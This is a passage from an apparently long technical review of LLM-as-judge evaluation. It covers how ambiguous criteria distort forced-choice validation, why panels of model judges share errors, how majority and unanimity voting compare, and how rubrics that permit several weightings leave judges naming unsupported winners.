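Judge A never considers both answers reasonable. It reports only "correct" on half of its runs and only "incorrect" on the other half. Judge B considers both reasonable as often as the humans do, but then picks "correct" three quarters of the time.

Judge A matches the humans' forced choices exactly, while judge B is 20 points off, but judge B matches their response sets better. Guerdan and colleagues recommend comparing response sets by mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between the human shares and the judge's. The error is 0 for judge B and (0.3² + 0.1²)/2 = 0.05 for judge A.

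The difference affects decisions. Suppose a journal wants to send a proof for further review if more than half of qualified raters would consider "incorrect" a reasonable verdict. The journal would send this proof if it used the human raters' or judge B's figure of 60%, but not if it used judge A's figure of 50%. The journal could also set the threshold at a tenth or nine tenths. A low threshold sends a proof to review when only a few raters see a problem, so the choice depends on how much harm a missed error would do.

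The study also proves that two measures are certain to rank judges in the same order only if one always rises with the other. Otherwise, the two rankings are reversed for some judges and some human ratings. The proof uses only a single item, so it shows that reversals can happen but not how often.

### Simulated judges

Guerdan and colleagues simulated 50 judges and 100 items to find out when reversals matter. A simulation helps because the researcher knows every response set. They varied how often a rater picked one particular answer from a set that contained it, from about half to about twice the rate expected by chance.

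When the task was fully specified, the judges selected with each measure were of similar quality. This was also true for ambiguous items if the humans and the judges leaned the same way. When they leaned in opposite directions, the judges selected with measures based on majority labels, such as Krippendorff's alpha and the hit rate, were noticeably worse. The hit rate is the share of items on which the judge's most common answer matches the humans'.

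Reporting errors harmed the choice of judge less, even at a rate of 30%. Every simulated judge was scored against the same distorted human ratings, so the distortion rarely changed the judges' ranking. This result is less certain for real judges, because the simulated ones made no reporting errors and differed randomly from the humans. A real judge may overlook the same gap in a proof as a group of human graders, and the human errors would then favour that judge.

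The simulation also suggested that clarifying the criteria can reduce the number of human ratings needed. With one rating per item on a fully specified task, the researchers could choose a judge as well as they could with three ratings per item on an ambiguous one.

### Tests with real ratings

The first version of the study tested five commercial models on one task, rating the toxicity of online comments. It reported that the usual validation method chose a judge that performed 34% worse than the best alternative. The published version tests nine models on 11 tasks and reports that the chosen judge performed up to 31% worse. One task is toxicity, three concern whether one sentence follows from another, and seven concern summaries and conversations, including whether a summary is faithful to its source. Each model rated a sample of about 200 items per task under two prompts, giving a single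 answer under one and every answer that could reasonably apply under the other.

The models differed in how they chose between answers they judged reasonable, so they could not all have matched the human raters. Across tasks, ranking the judges by forced choices often placed a worse judge above a better one. In one comparison in Guerdan's notes, OpenAI's o3-Mini was the best judge but ranked only fourth by this method.

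The human side of the comparison is weaker because the datasets contained only forced choices. The researchers had to reconstruct the human response sets by assuming a value for β, the probability that a rater who answered "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic". If 40% of raters answered "toxic" and β is 0, then 40% consider "toxic" reasonable. If β is 0.3, the figure is 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 58%, and the comment now counts as toxic under a threshold of one half. The reconstruction also assumes that nobody who answered "toxic" would have accepted "not toxic".

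The results of the first version show how much depends on β. The figures below are the share of comments on which a judge reached the same decision as the reconstructed human ratings, with a threshold of one half:

| β | Best of the five judges | Judge chosen by hit rate | Judge chosen by squared error on response sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
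| 0.3 | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.96 |

Selecting by hit rate gave Claude Sonnet 3.5 every time. When β was 0.3, this judge was about a third worse than the best one, in line with the reported 34%. But when β was 0.2 or less, it was the best judge, and selecting by squared error gave Mistral Small, which was much worse. The case against the usual method on this task therefore holds only if β is fairly high, and the dataset is not enough to tell whether it is.

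Mistral Small was also the best judge when β was 0.3 or 0.4. Its score rose from 0.06 to 1.00 as β increased. A judge that accepted "toxic" for nearly every comment would show the same pattern, because a higher β makes more comments count as toxic. Mistral Small's perfect score may therefore be weak evidence that it can tell comments apart.

The published version tests more tasks and models, but it still assumes a value of β for the human raters. Its toxicity sample also contains only comments that raters disagreed on, where selection habits have more influence than usual. The 31% figure is the largest loss in these tests under the assumptions the researchers tried, so the average would be smaller. A study that collected response sets directly from people would give a firmer estimate.

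For researchers who have only forced-choice ratings, Guerdan's notes recommend repeating the ranking for several values of β or collecting some paired ratings. If neither is possible, the notes recommend Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the full distributions of human and judge answers. It distinguishes a 51% majority from a 99% majority but cannot recover the response sets.

### What the model assumes about raters

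In the model, error rates and selection habits can vary between items but not between raters. For a given item, two raters with the same stable response set are equally likely to misreport it, and two raters who report the same set have the same probability of picking any particular answer from it. Guerdan and colleagues describe the assumption about errors as a simplification they made to study the overall effect of errors.

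For a single population, the equation O = F(Eθ) holds even if raters differ, provided that E and F contain the population's average rates. Differences between raters matter when a researcher measures conversion rates in one group and applies them to another. Suppose experts and students have the same response sets as in the example, but undecided experts pick "correct" a quarter of the time and undecided students three quarters of the time. The students' answers are 70% "correct" and 30% "incorrect". Applying the experts' conversion rates to these answers gives an estimate that 44% of students consider "incorrect" reasonable. The true figure is 60%, so the estimate leads to the wrong decision if the threshold is one half.

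The same difficulty arises with panels of language models. The tests found that selection habits differ between models, so a correction measured on one may not suit another.

### Whether the results carry over to technical claims

None of the 11 tasks involved proofs or programs. The mathematical argument applies to any question with a fixed list of answers, so forced choice can hide ambiguity in a correctness criterion too. But the size of the effect and the meaning of θ could be quite different.

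The opinions of careful raters are a sensible target for toxicity, because whether a comment is toxic depends largely on how people take it, but careful raters can agree about a proof and be wrong. Suppose a proof is invalid because of a subtle gap that 70% of careful graders miss. Those graders would consistently endorse "correct", so the model includes their verdict in θ and does not treat it as a reporting error. The model has no term for whether the proof is valid, so a judge that accepts the proof on 70% of its runs has a squared error of 0, while a judge that finds the gap every time has a squared error of 0.49.

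Under this model, the researcher decides whose opinions θ describes, and can reduce this problem by restricting the population to specialists. This doesn't remove the problem, because specialists also miss errors. A formal proof or a test that exposes a bug is better evidence than any distribution of opinions, as long as it addresses the right interpretation of the criteria.

A criterion's writer may have intended only one reading. If the writer of the quicksort criterion meant worst-case time, a rater who accepts both verdicts has understood the wording accurately, but only "incorrect" fits what the writer meant. The response set shows that the wording is ambiguous, and the writer can then fix it by adding "worst-case". Guerdan and colleagues doubt that clearer instructions can remove all ambiguity from properties such as helpfulness, but a running-time bound is easier to clarify than a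 vague grade boundary.

Response sets can mislead if raters use them to express uncertainty. The prompts in the study asked for all options that "could reasonably apply", so a judge that cannot tell whether a 300-digit number is prime might select both "prime" and "not prime". A judge that had found two readings of the criteria could give the same response set. Asking for the reading behind each answer would help separate these cases, because the uncertain judge would have only one.

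Grades add a further difficulty because they allow many response sets. A question with k possible answers has 2^k − 1 possible response sets, so a five-point scale has 31 and the olympiad scale from 0 to 7 has 255. Guerdan and colleagues reduced a five-point scale to two answers because they had only eight human ratings per item, and proofs often have even fewer expert graders. Asking each grader for a range, such as 5 to 7, would be more manageable because eight grades allow only 36 ranges. But a range cannot express "0 or 7", which may be the right response set when a problem has two meanings.

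## Panels: why judges disagree, and why they share mistakes

Many evaluations give the same work to several judges and take the majority verdict. This works well if the judges err independently, but language models often make the same mistakes.

### The case for voting

The argument for voting goes back to a 1785 essay by the Marquis de Condorcet. In the version of his jury theorem given in *The doctrinal paradox* (2018), n jurors vote independently, and each has the same probability, above one half, of being right. The probability that the majority is right then rises towards 1 as n grows.

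Suppose five judges are each right 80% of the time, independently of one another. The probability that exactly three are right is 20.5%, that exactly four are right is 41.0%, and that all five are right is 32.8%. The majority is therefore right about 94% of the time. With nine such judges, it is right about 98% of the time.

If judges err independently and each is right less than half the time, a majority vote is right even less often than a single judge. For example, if each judge finds a subtle gap in a proof 40% of the time, a majority of five will find it only 32% of the time.

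The theorem also assumes there is one right answer. Suppose 60% of judges read the quicksort criterion as expected time and the rest as worst-case time. A random panel of five will pass the algorithm 68% of the time, and a panel of 101 will pass it 98% of the time. The larger panel's verdict is steadier, but as with repeated runs of one judge, it is no better evidence of what the criterion's writer meant.

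### Counting effective votes

Two judges' errors are correlated if one judge is more likely to be wrong when the other is. Let ρ be the average correlation between the errors of n judges, with 0 for independent errors and 1 for judges that are always wrong on the same items. The effective number of votes is

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from survey statistics. If each of n judges has an error with variance v, the share of judges who are wrong on an item has variance v/n when the errors are independent, and v(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n when their average correlation is ρ. The effective number of votes is the number of independent judges that would produce the same variance. Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.44 have 9/(1 + 8 × 0.44) = 1.99 effective votes. Adding more judges of the same kind barely helps, since the effective number cannot exceed 1/0.44, or about 2.3.

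Judges' errors can be correlated just because some items are harder than others. Suppose half the items are easy and every judge gets them right, while on the hard half each judge is independently right 60% of the time. Each judge is then right 80% of the time overall. But all the mistakes fall on the hard items, so the errors of any two judges have a correlation of 0.25, and a majority of five is right 84% of the time instead of the 94% it would reach if errors were independent across all items.

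The effective number of votes doesn't determine whether a panel beats its best member. *SynthAVE* (2026), a project that labels products for online shops, measured only about 2.6 effective votes from 21 combinations of model and prompt, yet the panel outperformed every individual judge. A panel of independent judges can also do worse than its best member. If one judge is right 95% of the time and the other four 70%, the majority is right only 90% of the time because the weaker judges can outvote the best one.

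### Nine judges, about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven developers, using 1,000 items from each of four datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it chooses which of two hypotheses fits a situation better. Each item in these three datasets has labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong when its answer differed from the most common label. In RewardBench, which has fixed labels, the judge chooses the better of two replies. Kohli averaged the correlation between errors over all 36 pairs of judges.

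| Dataset | Average correlation | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Simulated independent panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The best single judge beat the panel on three of the four datasets, and on the fourth, MNLI, the panel's lead of 0.2 points is within the noise. Kohli picked the best judge based on the same labels used to score it, which slightly inflates its score. Someone without labels wouldn't know which judge to pick.

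The last column comes from a simulation in which the judges kept their own error rates but voted independently. Kohli ran it separately for items with low, moderate or high human disagreement, so differences in difficulty cannot explain much of the shortfall. On MNLI, these differences explained about 7% of it, or 14% with ten levels of difficulty instead of three.

All nine judges agreed on 319 of the MNLI items, and 9% of those unanimous answers were wrong. If the judges had made errors independently at the same rates, all nine would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer.

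Kohli tried several remedies, with little success. Mixing models from different developers barely helped, because their errors were almost as correlated (0.39) as those of models from the same developer (0.44). The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60), came from different developers. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the average correlation on MNLI to 0.46. Established vote-weighting methods closed at most 11% of the gap to the simulated panel, except for one unstable method that did better on one dataset but worse than a plain majority vote on another.

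However, many of these "errors" are answers that a good number of people also gave. All nine judges were wrong on 51 MNLI items, and 36 of those were in the third of items on which people disagreed most. On average, 35% of people had chosen the panel's answer. Counting such an answer as an error treats a minority reading as a mistake. Ambiguity doesn't fully explain the shared errors, though, because the nine judges had only 2.7 effective votes even on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed.

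Kohli estimates that panels of people have about twice as many effective votes, between 4.0 and 5.8. But these panels were simulated by drawing ten answers at random from each item's pool of labels. This removes the effect of any habits that individual raters carry from item to item, so it probably makes people look more independent than they are.

None of these datasets tests technical correctness, but *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (Shu, 2026) found similar overlap on code. Seven judges assessed 3,241 programs without running them, and the reference labels came from a full set of tests. The panel had 2.61 effective votes and was right 82.4% of the time, while its best member was right 87.2% of the time. Since 80.4% of the programs were correct, a judge that accepted every program would have scored only two points below the panel.

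Shu then replaced one randomly chosen judge's vote with the result of running a fifth of the tests. Accuracy rose to 84.3%, but the effective number of votes stayed at about 2.6. That number is an average over all programs, and the new vote could change the outcome only on the 16% where the panel had split 4–3.

### Judges that repeat one another's errors

Judges can be wrong on the same item and still give different wrong answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models' wrong answers match. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same option 60% of the time. Random choice would give 33%, though part of the excess is expected because some wrong options are more tempting than others. More accurate models had more similar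 errors, even when they came from different companies.

A judge tends to mark a mistake as correct if it would have made the same mistake itself. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, especially models from the judge's own company.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested whether decision models make different mistakes from language models when they act as judges. A decision model returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no reasoning. The study compared two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three language models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. All five applied the same written criteria to essays, chatbot replies, chemistry answers and other work from seven public benchmarks that have human ratings. The test set contained 5,003 pairs,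 each consisting of one piece of work and one criterion.

Seven of the nine samples used graded scales. From each of these, Rao and Callison-Burch took the 12 pairs that Jev got wrong with the most confidence. The three language models gave 252 verdicts on these 84 pairs, and 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. For the Decider, the figure was 218 of 252 (86.5%).

The expected rate of repetition is based on how often each language model gave the same wrong answer on other work with the same criterion and human label. This accounts for habits the judges share, such as grading everything one level too low. The expected rates were 50.3% for Jev's errors and 47.9% for the Decider's, so shared severity doesn't fully explain why the judges made the same mistakes on particular pieces of work. These rates are for the most confident errors, which are an extreme sample. Across all of Jev's errors,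 the language models repeated between 58% and 68% in each sample, compared with an expected 27% to 54%.

Rao and Callison-Burch list several possible causes:

- The judges may read the criterion literally, while the human raters followed conventions that the criterion leaves out.
- The models may have picked up the same tendencies in training.
- The models may be reluctant to give the highest grades.
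- The raters may themselves have disagreed. This was so for 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors in the samples with several raters.

The essays show how an unwritten convention could affect grades. On the five-level grammar criterion, level 3 was "Some errors in grammar and usage". The raters had been trained to grade English learners in grades 8 to 12, so they had a sense of how many errors were usual for such writers. The models had only the written criterion, which described level 5 as "native-like facility", and most of them graded far too low. When Rao and Callison-Burch raised every Gemini grade by one level across the six essay criteria, exact matches with the human labels rose from 30% to 60%.

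Another criterion asked whether a reply in a conversation "uses that fact well", but 18 replies had no fact to use. The raters marked the criterion as met for all 18, while Jev marked it as unmet for 16 and each language model did so for at least 12. Both readings are defensible, and a similar question arises in mathematics when no case satisfies a theorem's conditions. The raters did not always follow the wording more closely than the models, though. Two of three raters labeled an answer "Entirely accurate" when it contained a factual mistake that all three language models pointed out.

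The Decider's results complicate the explanation based on conventions. It received the same essay criteria as the other judges, with no examples, yet one of its modes matched the human label 51.0% of the time, about as often as the two raters matched each other (51.4%). Its published training data doesn't explain this. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that their data cannot separate the possible causes, because they never reworded a criterion to see whether the errors would disappear.

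*JuryProbe* (2026) suggests testing a fact-checking panel on a calibration set before using it. If its judges tend to accept the same false claims, each later acceptance needs a check against outside evidence.

### Four causes of disagreement

Judges that share many mistakes can still disagree often, and random variation is the simplest cause. Shu took 15 individual votes on programs that had split the panel 4–3 and asked the judge in each case for its verdict five times. In 3 of the 15 cases, the verdict changed at least once, and one changed vote can reverse a 4–3 decision.

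Judges also differ in strictness. In Shu's panel, the most lenient judge rejected 10.5% of the programs and the strictest rejected 52.6%, although only 19.6% were wrong. A majority vote can cancel out one unusually strict judge. The *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) uses a panel of three partly because Gemini 3.1 Pro was consistently stricter than the other two. But a panel with several strict judges will be strict too. When Shu's panel split 4–3, it wrongly rejected a third of the correct programs, compared with 7.5% when the margin was wider.

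Skill is harder to separate from strictness, because a strict judge rejects more bad work simply by rejecting more of everything. A skilled judge rejects bad work much more often than good work. Because most of Shu's programs were correct, a lenient judge could score well without being skilled. After correcting for this, Shu still found that the stricter judges tended to be worse at telling correct programs from incorrect ones, though seven judges are too few to show a general pattern.

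One of Shu's examples is clearly a failure of skill, because no reading of the task justifies the verdict that most of the judges gave. The task was to count the n-digit numbers that start or end with 1. For n > 1, 10^(n−1) of them start with 1, 9·10^(n−2) end with 1 and 10^(n−2) do both, so the answer is 18·10^(n−2). Four of the seven judges rejected a program that used this formula, one of them because of its own mistaken derivation.

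The fourth cause is that judges read the criterion differently. This kind of disagreement should persist when the judges run again, cluster on particular items and remain when the judges describe the work in the same way. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) suggests how much the criterion matters. Three models, given a list of errors that the researchers had planted in a paper, checked whether a review had found them. The correlation between any two judges' verdicts was at least 0.90. A nearly identical panel then decided, without a list, whether other criticisms of the papers were real or spurious, and the correlations fell to between 0.32 and 0.58. The second task is harder as well as more ambiguous, so ambiguity may explain only part of the drop.

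### The Thai bar examination

Akarajaradwong and colleagues' study of Thai bar-exam essays is the clearest case of judges disagreeing because they read the criteria differently. Three examiners and 26 language models graded the same 15 answers, using the same question, model answer and official regulation.

The regulation sets the grade band by the final answer and the quality of the reasoning. An answer with the right conclusion earns 0 or 1 if the reasoning is "unusable" and 7 or 8 if it is "good". Three of the 15 answers fell into the regulation's gap, with the right conclusion but no citation of the decisive section of the legal code. (The paper's abstract counts five contested answers, which is every answer to that question.)

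One of the three answers explained the principle behind the missing section, an exception for people who act in good faith, but never named the section. Examiner A considered the omission decisive and gave 1 out of 10. Examiners B and C considered it a flaw in otherwise good reasoning and gave 7 and 8. All three examiners accepted the conclusion. Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, the models studied most closely, all named the missing section in their comments on all three answers.

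General strictness cannot explain the split. A's average grade was less than one point below B's and C's on the 12 other answers, but more than five points below on the three contested answers. Random variation is also an unlikely explanation, since A graded all three the same way.

These few contested answers lowered measured reliability much more for the examiners than for the models. Krippendorff's alpha for all 15 answers was 0.36 for the examiners and 0.77 for the three models. Without the contested answers, it was 0.73 and 0.79. A reader who saw only the first pair of figures might conclude that the models were more reliable graders in general.

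Most models graded closer to B and C than to A. On the contested answers, 22 of the 26 averaged 5 or more, and three fell between the two readings. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to A, with grades of 0.5, 1 and 5.5. No model consistently graded as A did, regardless of size, developer or price.

"Siding with the majority" is only a loose description, though. On the answer about good faith, the three closely studied models gave 5.5 or 6 for reasoning they considered "acceptable", a third position between the examiners' two. A middling average may also not reflect any interpretation. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each of the 15 answers either 3.5 or 7.5, so its average of 4.8 on the contested answers comes from how it used the scale.

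If a researcher chooses judges by how well they agree with the examiners' average, a judge that shares A's reading won't be chosen, because A is only one of three examiners. The resulting panel would agree closely on the other reading. Akarajaradwong and colleagues point out that the regulation allows both readings, and a vote of two examiners to one is weak evidence about which is better.

The study concerns law, with one regulation and three examiners who hadn't met to agree on difficult cases, so its percentages shouldn't be applied to proofs or programs. But disagreement over proofs can arise the same way, because their marking schemes also have gaps. For example, a scheme may not specify how many points to deduct when a proof relies on a standard theorem without naming it.

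### When the majority contradicts itself

Some verdicts depend on two separate questions. Suppose three judges assess a solution to a problem that may be badly worded. They must decide whether the solution solves the problem as written, and whether the wording matches what the problem's author intended. The solution addresses only the written problem, so it solves the intended one only if both answers are yes.

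| | Solved as written? | Wording matches the intent? | Intended problem solved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's verdicts are inconsistent even though each judge's are consistent. Two of the three judges say that the problem is solved as written, and two say that the wording matches the intent, but two deny that the intended problem is solved. This is the discursive dilemma, also known as the doctrinal paradox. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) illustrates it with a court that must decide whether there was a valid contract, whether the defendant broke it and whether the defendant is therefore liable. According to *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021), which has a similar example about a traffic accident, the paradox gave rise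 to the field of judgment aggregation.

Judges 2 and 3 disagree on both questions, but a reader who saw only their final verdicts would think they agreed. Judge 2 has found a problem with the wording, so someone needs to establish what the author meant. Judge 3 has found a gap in the proof, so someone needs to check the proof.

A panel can vote on each question and combine the results, or vote only on the conclusion. Voting on each question accepts more good solutions, but also more bad ones. Suppose each of three judges is right 80% of the time on each question, independently. If the true answer to both questions is yes, the panel accepts the solution 80% of the time by voting on each question and 70% by voting on the conclusion. The 10% difference comes from cases where the votes form the pattern in the table. If exactly one of the true answers is no, the panel wrongly accepts the solution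 about 9% of the time by voting on each question and about 7% by voting on the conclusion.

### Majority or unanimity

A panel can also require every judge to pass the work. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) compared the two rules on 1,000 olympiad proofs that human experts had graded from 0 to 7, with 6 or more as a pass. The panel was GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-31B, and each judge saw a correct reference solution. In the table, precision is the share of proofs passed by the panel that the experts also passed, and recall is the share of proofs passed by the experts that the panel also passed.

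| Proofs | Rule | Precision | Recall | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | Majority | 74.4% | 91.2% | 86.3% |
| All 1,000 | Unanimity | 85.5% | 77.7% | 87.9% |
| 600 of these, held out | Majority | 77.6% | 92.3% | 87.3% |
| 600 of these, held out | Unanimity | 86.1% | 78.3% | 87.3% |
| 435 from ProofBench | Majority | 78.6% | 81.9% | 91.3% |
| 435 from ProofBench | Unanimity | 88.7% | 58.5% | 89.4% |

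On the full set, requiring a unanimous vote instead of a majority cut the number of wrongly accepted proofs from 107 to 45 but led to 46 more good proofs being rejected. Unanimity had slightly higher overall agreement with the experts, but the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance.

Grayzel had planned to use the majority rule and noticed the advantage of unanimity only while analysing the results, so that advantage may have been due to luck. Grayzel therefore predicted that unanimity would also do better on the 600 proofs not used in the exploration, but the two rules tied on those. On ProofBench, a separate benchmark, the majority rule agreed with the experts more often. Neither rule is better overall, but unanimity had higher precision and lower recall in all three tests, so that trade-off is well supported. The lower recall follows partly from the definition, because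 every proof that passes unanimously also passes by majority.

A panel that passes a proof only when every judge does is at least as strict as its strictest member. On the full set, adding Gemma to DeepSeek and GPT-OSS changed the result for only one proof, which Gemma failed and the other two passed. Some of the benefit of unanimity can come from running a single model repeatedly. When Grayzel ran GPT-OSS three times on 200 proofs and required three passes, its agreement with the experts rose from 85% on a typical single run to 89%.

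Most of the 45 wrong unanimous passes came from the grading scale. The judges could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7, but the experts had given 32 of those proofs a 4 or a 5. A judge that assessed such a proof as mostly right had to choose between 1, a clear fail, and 6, a pass.

Grayzel also had a stronger model, GPT-5.5, regrade 40 of the proofs on which the unanimous panel and the experts disagreed. It agreed with the experts on 22 and with the panel on 18. Its decision often depended on a single technical question, such as whether an olympiad solution may cite a classical theorem without proving it, which is a matter of convention.

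The voting rule can considerably change the findings of other studies, too. In *Privacy Washing* (2026), three judges looked for contradictions in companies' privacy policies. In one collection, a majority of the judges confirmed 32 contradictions at 15 companies, but all three confirmed only 12 at 8 companies. This difference was larger than the study's margins of sampling error.

Requiring unanimous approval becomes impractical as the number of votes grows. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested 12 models that check citations. Flagging a citation if any model objected caught 99.5% of the bad ones but also flagged 88% of the good ones. Requiring a majority to object caught 78% of the bad ones and flagged 19% of the good ones. Repeated runs of one judge have the same problem. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes "pessimistic voting", which rejects a solution if any of 16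 judgments rejects it. If each judgment independently rejects a correct proof 5% of the time, this rule rejects it 56% of the time.

When a criterion is ambiguous, a unanimity rule in effect requires the work to be correct under every reading the panel's judges take. If 60% of judges take the expected-time reading of the quicksort criterion, a random panel of five will pass the algorithm unanimously only 8% of the time. That strictness may suit a user who needs the algorithm to meet the criterion under both readings. But the rule doesn't protect that user if all the judges take the same reading, and in the Thai study almost none of the models took examiner A's.

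Majority voting can also overrule a judge that notices the ambiguity. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) studied judges that could label the evidence for a claim as supporting, refuting or conflicting. In almost half of the cases where the panel wrongly chose a side, one judge had reported a conflict and the other two had outvoted it. When a single report of conflict was enough to stop the panel from choosing a side, the panel recognised 89% of real conflicts, up from 77%, but its accuracy on claims with clear evidence fell from 78% to 67% because judges sometimes reported conflicts that weren't there.

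## Controlled experiments: changing the criteria and comparing the verdicts

If judges disagree because a criterion is ambiguous, changing the criterion should change their verdicts. Three studies from 2026 kept the work being judged the same, varied the criteria or how the judges received them, and compared the verdicts. A fourth measured how often judges disagree on different types of criterion.

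None of the four studies used proofs or whole programs. The most technical material was short arithmetic tasks, college chemistry answers and reports on AI research questions. The rest was news summaries, medical conversations and chatbot replies, so the effect sizes may not carry over to technical work.

### When a rubric supports a winner

Pan and colleagues, who named the problem of silent value completion, illustrate their test for support with the question "How can I get to campus?" Answer A suggests walking or taking the bus and adds that walking is free. Answer B briefly recommends one option. The rubric has four criteria but no rule for ranking them.

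| Criterion | Met by | Weighting 1 | Weighting 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives two ways to travel | A only | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Says something about the cost | A only | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Recommends a single option | B only | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Is no longer than 12 words | B only | 0.15 | 0.35 |

Under weighting 1, A scores 0.70 and B scores 0.30, so A leads by 0.40. Under weighting 2, B leads by 0.40. The rubric permits both weightings and any between them, so A's lead can range from −0.40 to +0.40.

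The test finds A's smallest and largest lead over B under any permitted weighting. If the smallest is above zero, the rubric supports A. If the largest is below zero, the rubric supports B. Otherwise it supports neither, as in this example. When the limits on the weights are linear, such as "no weight below 0.1", both values can be found with linear programming, a standard optimization method.

The original rubric does not decide between A and B, but its writer can settle the case by adding a limit on the weights. Suppose the criterion about two ways to travel and the one about cost must each have a weight of at least 0.3. A's two criteria then have at least 0.6 of the total weight and B's have at most 0.4, so A wins by at least 0.2.

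Pan and colleagues call this step explicit completion. It is part of their identified-first evaluation, which separates three questions: whether the rubric supports the verdict, what premise someone added to reach a verdict, and how often the verdict matches the judgment of the person it is meant to represent.

If we know only that every criterion has a positive weight, the test reduces to the strict Pareto rule, under which an answer wins only if it does better on at least one criterion and worse on none.

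The test assumes that strength on one criterion can make up for weakness on another. That assumption often fails for correctness, because no amount of clarity makes up for a false step in a proof. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that vetoes and strict priorities need separate rules.

### Judges that name a winner without support

TradeoffBench, the benchmark Pan and colleagues built around this test, has 700 small tasks, such as adding numbers, picking the larger of two numbers and converting units. Its five yes-or-no criteria are whether an answer is correct, includes two required facts, follows a format, stays within a word limit and contains a required word. A program generates and checks every answer, so there is no dispute about which criteria each one meets.

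The 4,200 pairs of answers include 1,345 conflicts, in which each answer does better on some criterion. The other pairs serve as controls. One answer wins under the Pareto rule in 2,566 of them, and the answers are equal in 289.

Some of the conflicts would look easy to a person, such as one between a wordy correct answer and a concise wrong one. A rubric that gave correctness at least as much weight as completeness, and completeness at least as much as each of the other criteria, would settle 496 of the 1,345 conflicts and leave the other 849 without a supported winner.

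In the main test, six open-weight models judged the pairs without reasoning first. They saw only a list of five entries, each stating whether A did better, B did better or the two were equal, and not the answers themselves. The prompt stated the Pareto rule, prohibited weights, priorities and majority counting, and offered a separate label for conflicts. All six models were right on every control, but each named a winner in some conflicts.

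| Model | Conflicts in which it named a winner | Conflicts in which it named the same winner after A and B swapped places |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 8.8% | 0% |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 10.4% | 7.6% |
| OLMo-Hybrid-7B | 17.6% | 4.6% |
| Phi-4-14B | 22.4% | 12.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.7% | 5.4% |
| GLM-4-9B | 81.1% | 13.1% |

Many of these choices did not reflect a consistent judgment of the trade-off, as the last column shows. Of the 2,233 unsupported winners in the original order, only 577 (26%) still won after the swap. In 766 of the conflicts, GLM-4-9B picked whichever answer was labeled A both before and after the swap, so position bias explains much of its high rate.

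All 577 stable choices favoured the answer that won more criteria, although the prompt prohibited majority counting. In the 518 conflicts where each answer won the same number of criteria, no model made a stable choice.

The models picked a winner far more often when given an ordinary prompt that asked which answer was better overall and allowed a tie. Every model did so in at least 96% of the 849 harder conflicts. The prompt allowed this, but the result suggests that these models rarely decline to pick a winner unless the prompt gives them a rule for when to do so.

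### What reasoning fixes

Pan and colleagues next tested Qwen3-8B, EXAONE-4.0-32B and Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning switched on and off. Five criteria with three possible results each give 3⁵ = 243 combinations, of which 180 are conflicts. Each model judged every conflict in both orders, in three formats and with three random seeds, for 9,720 judgments in total.

With reasoning off, the models named a winner in 2,075 of these judgments (21%). With reasoning on, they did so only in the two cases already mentioned. Qwen3-8B missed an entry in the list in one case, and in the other EXAONE's output stated that the criteria conflicted four to one but still named the majority's winner. The models judged all the controls correctly with reasoning on, so they were not simply withholding every verdict.

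The format also made a large difference when reasoning was off. Qwen3-8B named an unsupported winner in 79% of conflicts when the entries were words, 28% when they were the numbers −1, 0 and +1, and 8% when they were rows of a table. These rates partly reflect general unreliability, because the model also failed some controls when reasoning was off.

Reasoning helped the models apply a rule they had been given. To see how a strong judge behaves with and without such a rule, Pan and colleagues gave GPT-6.1-sol the full text of 200 conflicts, each in both orders. With the Pareto rule in the prompt, it declined to name a winner all 400 times. They then gave no rule for the trade-off and asked for a comparison on each criterion and an overall verdict. The judge could add an explanation or decline to name a winner.

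GPT-6.1-sol now named a winner in 176 of the 400 cases (44%), although its own comparisons showed a conflict in all 400. It stated the premise behind its choice in 52 of the 176, was unclear in 5, and left the premise unstated in the other 119 (29.8% of the 400 conflicts).

How often it named a winner depended on how lopsided the conflict was:

| Criteria won by each answer | Cases | Cases with a winner |
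|---|---|---|
| 1 against 1 | 148 | 5% |
| 2 against 2 | 24 | 8% |
| 2 against 1 | 156 | 66% |
| 3 against 2 | 6 | 83% |
| 3 against 1 | 42 | 83% |
| 4 against 1 | 24 | 96% |

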